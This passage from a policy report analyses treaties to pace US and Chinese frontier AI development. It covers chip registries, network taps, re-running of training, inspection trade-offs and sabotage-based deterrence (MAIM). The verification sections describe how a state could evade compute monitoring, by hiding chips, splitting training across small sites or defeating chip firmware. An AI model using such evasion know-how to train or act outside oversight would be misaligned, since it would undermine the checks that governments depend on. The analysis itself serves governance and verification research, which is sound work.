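| US-only or allied pacing | United States, perhaps with allies | Any limit on domestic frontier development | Until China is close to catching up | The lead is long enough, or China slows when the United States does |

### Concentration of power

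The MIRI draft would have two governments decide who may own large chip clusters and which AI research is legal. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers but argue that the present course is worse, because if a company built superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They propose to define the treaty's powers narrowly, make their use public and have several countries share control. Their argument is strong if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away, the treaty would create the new powers long before the danger that justifies them.

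Critics of Plan A worry more about surveillance. Its data centres would give governments physical access to people's conversations with AI systems, at a time when people would use AI for nearly everything. According to one critique, the plan reserves at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for services that are guaranteed to keep no record of users' conversations, and allows up to 100 billion for services without that protection. A commenter adds that any government able to carry out Plan A could also carry it out without the privacy protections.

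The plan's author replied that the plan would still work with far more private computing, and that surveillance would be worse if a few companies or governments controlled AI in secret. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* also rejects the comparison with a police state. But that defence concerns tracking chips, which reveals little about the people who use them and is far less intrusive than reading their conversations.

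An early halt would need less of this surveillance than a late one. Inspectors who only want to rule out new training can look for signs such as heavy traffic between chips, without seeing what people ask models. Once countries have models that are dangerous to use, inspectors must also find out what people are doing with them.

### Lost benefits

Scher and colleagues admit that a halt would give up useful AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Their exceptions for medicine, self-driving cars and other specific uses would reduce the loss, but general-purpose models would stop improving, possibly for decades.

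Semafor reported that Plan A drew similar criticism from people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Kokotajlo answered, "We're not exactly de-growthers." In the story, the economy grows so fast that countries agree to limit growth to one doubling a year, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and the government pays everyone a dividend. Astral Codex Ten argues that this "slow" future would be richer than most opponents of regulation expect from a fast one. That is true only if AI can transform the economy within about a decade. If it can't, the plan won't produce the wealth it promises, but much of the danger will also be absent.

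Whether a delay is worth accepting depends on how risky racing would be. Carlsmith estimated that another year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, so ten years would have to cut it by roughly 1 to 10 points. Kokotajlo thinks people would more likely than not lose control of AI in a race, and puts the chance of catastrophe under Plan A at 15%. Those estimates easily justify the delay. Someone who puts the risk of racing at 5% could expect the delay to reduce it by at most five points, and might reasonably reject it.

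### Research that nobody can police

Research is harder for inspectors to monitor than chips, which they can count, but Scher and colleagues argue that few people have the skills to advance frontier AI. They estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Governments could interview these people, track where they work and protect whistleblowers. Most researchers also want to obey the law, so a ban would discourage many of them even if it were hard to enforce. But Scher and colleagues concede that a handful of people with ordinary computers could explore an entirely different approach to AI undetected.

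Automated research weakens their case further, because watching 5,000 people is not enough if AI systems can do the same work. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable of this, but METR's October 2026 study of Anthropic suggests that this has changed. Because the draft would let people keep using existing models, a treaty signed now would also have to control what those models do. According to the draft, this would need more invasive inspections.

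Instead of banning most research, Plan A would make companies publish it, which would remove much of the reward for a discovery. But a secret project could use the published work without publishing its own. *total research transparency would be nice*, a post that supports the plan, calls this openness the main way countries would decide what to regulate. Openness would work best against companies that break the rules openly or by mistake, and worst against a government that planned to cheat from the start.

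### A permanent freeze

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would both have to agree to any permanent increase in the limits. Either could therefore keep the freeze in place after the danger had passed, perhaps because it was behind and preferred that neither side advance. Scher and colleagues want the limits to be hard to loosen because companies would constantly press for looser ones. They add that leaders can always shorten a long planned halt, but may find that a short one wasn't enough. Other members could object at review conferences every three years but would have no vote.

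The pause in Plan A is less likely to become permanent because the plan treats excessive delay as dangerous and gives the pause a purpose. But the plan still allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Any treaty strict enough to stop a premature restart will carry some risk of lasting too long. Negotiators could reduce that risk by agreeing in advance what evidence would be enough to lift each limit, and by letting the restrictions expire unless both countries renewed them. However, an expiry date would also give each country a reason to prepare for the race to resume.

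### Countries that stay out

Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would reach the frontier in perhaps a couple of years. Under their draft, countries that refused to join would generally be unable to buy AI chips or chipmaking equipment from members, though they could still rent monitored chips. Members could sanction any that tried to build superintelligence anyway. Plan A relies more on rewards, offering other countries data centres, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth.

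In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Plan A takes worldwide participation for granted. The plan would put American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that each side could destroy the other's data centres without attacking its territory. Friedman points out that Mongolia and Canada are sovereign countries with their own interests and would have to agree to host the data centres.

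The concentration of the chip industry limits the problem of countries outside the treaty, at least at first. Such a country would struggle to build up computing power without parts from members. Its best chance would be for algorithms to improve until it needed far fewer chips. The treaty's power over non-members would then depend on how well members had controlled research at home.

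## Checking that the parties comply

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping the agreement. Suppose the United States and China agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and one declares that no training run in its data centres exceeded the limit. The other can believe this only if it knows that the list of data centres is complete and that the chips in them did only the work their owners reported.

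Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the task into tracking new chips, finding undeclared existing chips, and monitoring chips at known sites. They compared eight sets of proposals and found that the proposals focus mostly on known sites, although finding undeclared chips is the hardest part. This imbalance matters because, as Baker and colleagues (2025) put it in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a system of checks is only as strong as its weakest part.

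### Counting the chips

A chip registry would record the serial number, owner and location of every AI chip. New chips are fairly easy to register because TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the high-bandwidth memory they need comes only from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today, since nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips.

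The chips that companies have already bought are a bigger problem. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's data, researchers have traced 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the rest could be traced, but that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large sites, accounts for 15% of the chips.

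AI Futures thinks inspectors would miss 1.5% of existing chips, or about 300,000. If those were all as fast as Nvidia's H100 and in one place, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten days. They would probably be scattered among many owners and countries, but counting chips alone can't show that nobody broke the limit.

To confirm where a chip is, an inspector can visit it and read its serial number, or watch a live video tour. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank IAPS, describes visits as effective but too laborious for routine use. It takes less work to have a server at a known location send the chip a message and time its signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, provided nobody has stolen its signing key. This can show that a chip is still in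 the right region, but not what it is computing.

### Finding large sites

A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and turns nearly all of it into heat, so it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. These look unusual beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

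The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every site above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four sites are too few to establish the smallest size it can detect, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. But if the threshold is roughly 10 MW, satellite images can be used to enforce only some limits. The times in this table assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

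| H100s at one site | Power | Appearance from above | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Distinctive, and difficult to hide | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Distinctive unless someone hides it | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Like many commercial buildings | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 9½ months | 79 years |

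A site too small for satellites to recognise would need years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP by itself, but it could exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. A treaty with a limit that low would have to rely much more on registries, informants and inspections.

Electricity records can help inspectors find data centres because these draw nearly constant power day and night. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. But a site that uses 0.1 MW is hard to pick out from millions of ordinary businesses. Inspectors would also need records from local power companies, and a cheating government could falsify those records. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined government might hide a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100 chips.

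### Checking the work at a declared site

From the outside, a permitted training run looks the same as a forbidden one. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to tell them apart that much later work builds on. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) It works as follows:

1. At random moments, each chip's firmware, its built-in software, copies the part of the model's weights that the chip is holding. It stores a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes.
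2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and some intermediate versions of the weights.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, check them for tampering and collect the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer supplies the transcript of the run that produced it. Inspectors test the transcript by re-running parts of the training and comparing the results.
5. A genuine transcript shows how much computation the run used, and therefore whether it broke the limit.

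To hide a forbidden run, the developer would need a false transcript that leads to exactly the same weights. Shavit thinks this is probably very hard, but doesn't prove it.

Inspectors don't have to check every chip. If a share q of the chips holds evidence of a forbidden run, the chance of finding some by checking s chips is

1 − (1 − q)^s

If 1% of the chips hold evidence, inspectors need to check about 230 to have a 90% chance of catching the developer, however many chips there are. Shavit calculated how many checks a year would give a 90% chance of detecting a run within a month of its end, assuming each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average.

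| Size of the forbidden run | Checks a year among 100,000 chips | Checks a year among 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 24,300 | 2.43 million |

Large training runs are easy to catch because they involve many chips. Shavit estimated that if the world had 10 million chips, each three times as fast as the H100, 232 inspectors could police a worldwide limit of 10²⁵ FLOP by each checking 1,000 chips a year. By the same calculation, the 20.2 million chips that now exist would require about 470 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

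The method has several weaknesses. The calculation covers only runs that reach at least twice the limit, so inspectors would have to set their own target at half the limit. Many older chips lack the security features that the firmware needs. Scientists use the same chips for work such as climate modelling, and Shavit found no reliable way to distinguish this from training, so some chips would have to be exempt. A government with physical possession of its chips can also defeat their firmware, so inspectors have to look for physical damage.

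### Watching the network instead of the chip

A new security feature in chips would take years to become common, and the other side might not trust it, because nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) therefore prefer to put checking devices in the network that connects the chips. These devices can use older technology that both countries can inspect or make together, and a focused effort might install them within months.

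*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from MIRI, describes how one country could check the computations on another's AI servers. Network taps copy the traffic entering and leaving the servers and compute a hash of it. The data centre's owner keeps the traffic, and the checking country receives only the hashes. Later, the checking country chooses some hashes at random, and the owner loads the matching records into sealed computers. These confirm that the records fit the hashes, repeat the computation and report only whether it was allowed. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%.

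Network traffic can reveal training because chips that train a model together have to exchange large updates to its weights, while chips that answer users mostly send text. An update to a trillion-parameter model is about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. If a treaty capped a group of chips at 10 megabytes a second, sending one update would take about 28 hours, but the chips could still serve most customers. Developers could respond by compressing updates or exchanging them less often, so a cap would slow training by an uncertain amount.

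A party might also cheat by hiding messages in the timing of the traffic or in unused parts of each data packet. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) specifies a gateway that removes these hidden signals. The gateway splits the light in the fibre-optic cable so that each side can use its own processors instead of trusting the other's. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost roughly as much as a small engineering team for a few months. The device would not cover undeclared chips.

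### Confidential proofs

A developer would prefer to prove that it obeyed the rules without revealing its data. Some leading AI chips already offer confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while the chip works and produces a signed statement of which code it ran. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that an auditor could use this to check whether a company is running the same model that outsiders tested, and that Anthropic has promised to build a prototype of a related technique. But anyone relying on the signed statement has to trust the chip's maker, and China has little reason to trust Nvidia, just as the United States has little reason to trust Huawei.

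Harack and colleagues propose adding a neutral data centre that the two countries would build and guard together. The developer would send its encrypted records there, the other country would send its secret tests, and neither would see the other's data. They recommend using both confidential computing and network taps, so that a cheater would have to defeat two independent systems.

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation followed certain rules, without revealing anything else about it. Such a proof would remove the need to trust any hardware. In 2023, Shavit judged such cryptographic methods far too slow for frontier training, and Cankaya still treats them as a fallback for when they mature.

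All these methods can produce false alarms, because a mismatch might come from a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit rather than from cheating. Cankaya expects inspectors' computers to screen millions of pieces of work a day, so even one error per million would produce false alarms daily. The agreement would collapse if the parties treated every alarm as a violation, but if they dismissed them all as malfunctions, real cheating could go unnoticed. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on how an investigation would proceed and how much more the accused side would have to reveal at each stage.

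### How mature the methods are

In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that countries could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions were deliberately pessimistic, including fast progress in algorithms and training spread efficiently over many small sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also finds that the methods most useful for a treaty are still in development, while most methods available now only monitor activity or support administrative controls.

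| Method | What it can show | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip | Feasible for new chips, with gaps for old ones |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Visits possible now, remote checks need secure chips |
| Satellites and power records | Where large sites are | Work above about 10 MW if nobody hides the site |
| Logging and partial re-running | What a chip trained | A pilot of re-running under way |
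| Network taps | Which work a group of chips did | Small prototypes |
| Confidential computing | Which code a chip ran | Available on some chips, unproven against a hostile state |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | That a computation followed the rules | Too slow for frontier training |

Engineers began building test systems in 2026. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware company Amodo Design describes a pilot that combines network taps and re-running on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips.

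Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a larger test, on 16 H100s in two servers at a government-funded research institute. The equipment will check where the chips are, how they are used and which model they run. Lucid wants to estimate the amount of computation to within 10% from power use, and to detect any unauthorised movement of the chips. The institute's specialists will attack the system without showing Lucid their plans, and will publish the results even if the system fails. The project is due to take 18 months and has no results yet.

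Lucid says that its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody knows how to extend it from two servers to 100,000 chips. It also cites Amodo's ratings of the field, according to which the algorithms have advanced well, but the security of the re-running servers, the installation of taps and physical audits are all behind schedule. Nobody had begun attacking re-running systems to find their flaws. Both companies would profit from demand for verification, so their modest account of the field is fairly credible.

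Governments wouldn't have to wait for this technology if they gave inspectors more physical access. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that such access can often replace missing technical tools. Inspectors could start counting chips and reading training records immediately, but they would see secrets that those tools are designed to protect.

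### Inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence services

Equipment at a declared site cannot reveal an undeclared one. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) examines ten methods for detecting forbidden training runs and data centres, and sorts them into three groups. Methods in the first group, such as satellites and spies, need little or no cooperation from the suspected country. Those in the second, such as inspections of data centres, chip factories and developers, need its permission. Those in the third need special rules about hardware.

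Human inspectors can notice things that a device wouldn't, such as a team of engineers with no declared project or an electricity bill too high for the declared work. An embedded evaluator might notice them earlier. Harack and colleagues think countries could set up such checks quickly but shouldn't rely on them alone, because people make mistakes and some inspectors may be spies.

Intelligence services can check whether a rival government has declared all its sites. This deters a government from leaving sites out, because it doesn't know what its rival has already found. But a government that accuses a rival in public may have to expose its source, so it might keep quiet about a violation it has detected.

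Whistleblowers become more likely as a secret project grows. Suppose each person who knows about a forbidden run has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 18% if 20 people know and 87% if 200 do.

### The conflict between transparency and security

In principle, any country could prove that it was complying by letting inspectors look everywhere. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that countries usually refuse because the inspectors would also learn things that could help the inspectors' side in a war or an arms race. Inspections therefore have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that they endanger the country being inspected.

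In their model, monitoring deters a country from secretly arming if

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the total benefit of the agreement, G is how much better off the cheat would be after succeeding than after being punished, k is the cost of the effort, and δ is the weight given to the next period. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

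Suppose δ is 0.9, S is 2, G is 6 and k is 0.1. If a secret project has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, monitoring has to expose at least 16% of attempts. If the chance is 30%, monitoring has to expose at least 78%. Faster AI research would therefore require much closer monitoring, even if nothing else changed.

Security sets an upper limit on τ. Above some level of openness, the inspecting country learns so much that it would do better to attack or resume the race than to keep the agreement. Call the lowest level that deters cheating τ_min and the highest safe level τ_max. An agreement that depends on inspection is possible only if

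τ_min ≤ τ_max

A country that can reach τ_min with satellites and spies alone doesn't need inspections. This is why the great powers could limit battleships between the world wars. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, where spies could count the hulls. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, which Britain opposed partly because they would have shown how poorly prepared its defences were.

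The theory fits these cases well, but Coe and Vaynman chose the cases themselves, and domestic politics can also prevent an agreement. The theory's main lesson for AI is that the difficulty of checking compliance depends on how closely inspectors have to look and what other secrets are in the same place.

The existence and location of large data centres are usually known already, so a country reveals little by declaring them. A list of small military sites would be much more sensitive, because a rival could use it to choose targets. Inspections inside a data centre might expose model weights, training methods, customers' conversations and military work. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment now, so that inspections will be easier to accept later.

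A device used to check compliance could leak ideas more easily than model weights. The weights of a trillion-parameter model contain about 8 trillion bits, so a device that could send out only 1,000 bits a second would need about 250 years to leak them. It could leak a 10-kilobyte description of a better training method in 80 seconds. The country with the better algorithms therefore has more to lose from inspections, even if nobody could use the inspections to steal a model.

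A country may also resist inspection when it has nothing to hide. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear for his own safety. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and inspectors wanted to enter his palaces and question the office that protected him. American officials took his resistance as evidence of hidden weapons, and this contributed to the 2003 invasion. Shavit suggests treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, but a country might refuse to open an AI laboratory only because it fears spies.

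### A missile treaty and a hidden weapons programme

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can reduce this conflict. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles were carried on mobile launchers, so satellites couldn't count them reliably. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept such inspections of their own factories either.

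In the second round, the United States proposed to inspect only one production plant. It also developed a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The final treaty let each side station inspectors outside one of the other's plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, and make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year at first. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by mid-1991. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile and left the treaty in 2019.

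Large training runs resemble these missiles in ways that would help inspectors. They need equipment that inspectors can count, at a limited number of sites, and a narrow test could in principle show whether a run is allowed without revealing how it works. A network tap would serve much the same purpose as the sensor at the factory gate. But AI inspectors would have to identify a computation, which they couldn't recognise by its size and shape as inspectors could a missile.

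The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian pharmaceutical work. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence in 1992.

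Most of the tens of thousands of people who worked in the programme knew only their own part, and those who knew more had good reason to fear punishment. A simple calculation based on the number of workers would have wrongly predicted that a whistleblower would expose the programme within months. Whistleblowers are therefore much less likely to expose a cheating state than a cheating company in a country that protects whistleblowers.

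Later attempts to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention failed. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft protocol on the grounds that it wouldn't catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the US objection was that the draft provided less transparency than is needed to detect cheating (τ_min) and more than a state can safely allow (τ_max).

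Research on algorithms resembles biological weapons research more than missile production. It can take place in ordinary offices, the same experiment may serve a permitted or a forbidden purpose, and the result can be a few pages of text. Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model a little further, is also hard to detect because it needs far fewer chips than the original training. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) finds that arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is deeply embedded in both the armed forces and the economy. AI increasingly fits this description.

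### Small clusters, better algorithms and AI researchers

As algorithms improve, inspectors have to find smaller sites. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every eight to 13 months, work that needs 10,000 H100s today will need only 1,000 in about two to four years. A project that satellites could probably detect now would then fit in an ordinary-looking building. An agreement would have to lower its limits as algorithms improved, and Shavit's table shows how quickly the number of inspections would rise.

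A developer could also split a forbidden run among many small sites. Each would look harmless, and new training methods that need less communication between sites make this increasingly practical. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such methods to make consumer graphics cards useful for training too, although nearly all proposals leave those cards unmonitored. Registering chips from the factory onwards would still help, since it doesn't depend on how large a site looks from the air. A registry is therefore urgent, because untracked chips will keep accumulating until it starts.

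If a treaty also restricted research on algorithms, as the MIRI draft would, inspectors would have to check compliance with that restriction too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how they could do it, but warns that studies of verification could teach cheats how to avoid detection.

AI agents that do research make secret projects harder to detect, because such projects would need fewer people and so would have fewer potential whistleblowers. But AI agents, unlike human researchers, need chips to work. As they take over more of the work, a country that controls its chips also controls more of its research. Inspectors would still have to distinguish agents that improve AI from agents that write ordinary software at the same data centre. To do that, they would need to know what people had asked the agents to do, and companies and armed forces will be especially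 reluctant to reveal this.

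## Penalties, inducements and the time needed to break out

Catching a cheat helps only if the other parties still have time to act. An agreement is stable when

detection time + response time < breakout time

Breakout time is how long a party that abandons the agreement needs to gain a decisive advantage. Better inspections help the other parties detect a breakout sooner, and planning penalties in advance helps them respond sooner. Inducements give parties less reason to leave.

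### A worked example

Suppose a country hides 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and starts a forbidden training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Together the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so the run takes 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days. If the other side needs 60 days to find the site and 30 to respond, it has about 200 days to spare.

Better algorithms reduce this margin. If they improve threefold a year, then two years later the same chips can reach the same capability in a ninth of the time, or about 32 days. The run would then end before anyone had found the site. A side that needs 90 days to detect and respond would become too slow after about 13 months.

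| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Where the figure comes from | Breakout time after two years | When 90 days becomes too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | Patel and Han's experiments with small models | 80 days | After 22 months |
| 2.8-fold to 3-fold | Estimates cited by Carlsmith and by Scher and colleagues | 32 to 37 days | After 13 to 14 months |
| 9-fold | Threefold progress at twice the speed | 4 days | After 6 months |

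The best current estimate is probably a two- to threefold improvement each year. The lowest figure in the table comes from direct measurements, but the runs measured were far smaller than those at the frontier. The highest is a guess about what automated research might do. METR found that Anthropic's overall progress had roughly doubled in speed by October 2026, but this doesn't show that algorithms alone improved at that rate.

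The example also assumes that the chips run without interruption, that the cheat has algorithms as good as anyone's, and that a 10²⁶ FLOP model would be decisive. The last assumption is the weakest. Companies have already built frontier models with less computing power, and none of those models gave anyone a decisive advantage. A cheat would probably also need chips for a lot of research. This may be why AI Futures estimated a breakout time of more than a decade for a secret project with about 30 times as many chips. But a cheat could save time by starting from an existing model.

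Some responses to cheating are much faster than others. If the honest side has a million declared chips, it can do the same training run in three days, so being ready to resume training is a strong deterrent. An embargo on new chips wouldn't stop a run on chips the cheat already had, and broader economic sanctions might take years to hurt. These slower penalties can still deter a government that cares about long-term relations with the other side, but they can't stop a 32-day breakout.

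Force is faster but much more dangerous. Treaties often leave the threat of force unstated, but Scher and colleagues state it in their draft to deter even leaders who wrongly believe that superintelligence would benefit them. This also let them describe when force would be acceptable, and they say it should stop once the threat it responds to is gone.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will threaten each other's AI projects even without a treaty. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), if a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Expecting this should deter every state from trying.

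The attacks would follow an escalation ladder, starting with covert sabotage and moving to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the other side a chance to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that frontier projects are easy targets now, because their data centres are too large and hot to move underground easily and most companies' security is lax. They want governments to discuss their red lines, accept inspections, and avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as preparation for a bid for dominance.

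Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is:

1. China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence (70%).
2. China would then carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months (60%).
3. The United States would back down instead of risking a world war (60%).

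Together these give about a 25% chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, will slow AI by six months or more. Delaney notes that the countries' roles could be reversed, and that Russia might have more reason to attack than China because it can't otherwise compete in AI.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each side can retaliate after a nuclear attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race and finds that this logic fails, because a follower can't strike back once the leader has an AI that dominates every field. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation, since the follower attacks before the leader finishes. This requires the follower to notice the danger in time.

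**Red lines.** Hendrycks and colleagues propose full recursive self-improvement as the main red line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that by then it may be too late to respond. A country could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would justify an attack. A more precise line may not help. One participant in the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the actual risk.

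Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years between the start of recursive self-improvement and superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also think vague red lines can deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly where the limit is. But a cyberattack that took down the power grid would be obvious to everyone, whereas a company can automate its research gradually and in private. METR needed 11 weeks and inside access to estimate how far Anthropic had automated its research.

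AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries would find it harder to observe each other's progress than Hendrycks and colleagues assume in MAIM, their deterrence plan. MIRI adds that the plan is circular, because a state is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but can't tell when to carry out the threat without them. Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a government that has prepared to attack on suspicion can do more damage if its suspicion is wrong.

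**Whether sabotage would work.** An attack might only delay a project. MIRI points out that developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that a state gains little by giving in to the threat, because stopping its project would leave it about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still push a determined rival to spend money on defences and choose less risky methods.

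Repeated delays could be enough to stop a project in some cases. If each attack sets the project back by three months and the attacker can strike every two months, it never finishes. But this would require a continuing campaign against a nuclear power, whose defences would improve.

**Escalation.** If AI projects became hard to sabotage covertly, states could threaten them only with missiles, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls dangerously unstable. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals its models or attacks its AI infrastructure. Each country would then be threatening to punish the attacks that MAIM depends on. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja think this description fits a bid for total dominance much better.

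Delaney lists ways to make escalation less likely, such as building data centres far from cities and military bases, and not giving them the highest level of cybersecurity. The second idea has a serious drawback, because weaker security would expose a project to theft as well as sabotage, and a thief with a copy of the best model could break out much sooner.

The critics have the stronger argument against using sabotage in place of an agreement. Sabotage is more plausible as a way to enforce an agreement, because inspections would make red lines easier to monitor and the parties could agree in advance on what counts as a violation. Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this and say that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification.

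The United States could also try to lengthen breakout time by making itself harder to defeat, so that a party that broke the agreement would need a larger lead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends a more resilient AI industry and better defences against AI-enabled weapons, whether or not AI development slows.

### Throttling China to get a deal

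The United States can put pressure on China without attacking it, by restricting what China buys. In the Lawfare article *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) and Simon Goldstein argue that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore think the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI progress, and to stop throttling it in exchange for a deal in which both countries pace themselves.

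An example with invented numbers shows why this might work. Suppose Chinese leaders value drawing level with the United States at 10, staying second at 3 and falling far behind at 0. They think that without a deal they have a 50% chance of drawing level and will otherwise stay second. Competing is then worth 6.5 to them, so they would reject a deal that kept them second. If throttling cut their chance of drawing level to 10% and otherwise left them far behind, competing would be worth only 1, so they would prefer the deal.

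But once the United States lifted the throttling, competing would be worth 6.5 again, and China would have a reason to break the deal. The United States would need to be able to restore the pressure quickly, or offer China something better than second place. Salib's reason therefore also matters for keeping a deal after it is made.

Under Amodei's plan, the United States would instead seek a safety agreement with China while "holding the line on export controls". A penalty that China suffers whether or not it signs gives it no reason to sign. In the example, if the controls stayed in place and left China far behind, signing would be worth 0 to China and competing would be worth 1.

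Amodei would also use the controls to protect a lead that gives American companies time to be careful. Anthropic thinks tighter controls and action against distillation could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that talks with China go best when the American advantage is large. The claim about talks makes sense if they cover things China would want anyway, such as warnings about accidents, but it is much less convincing if China has to slow down too.

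### Shared warning signs and brakes

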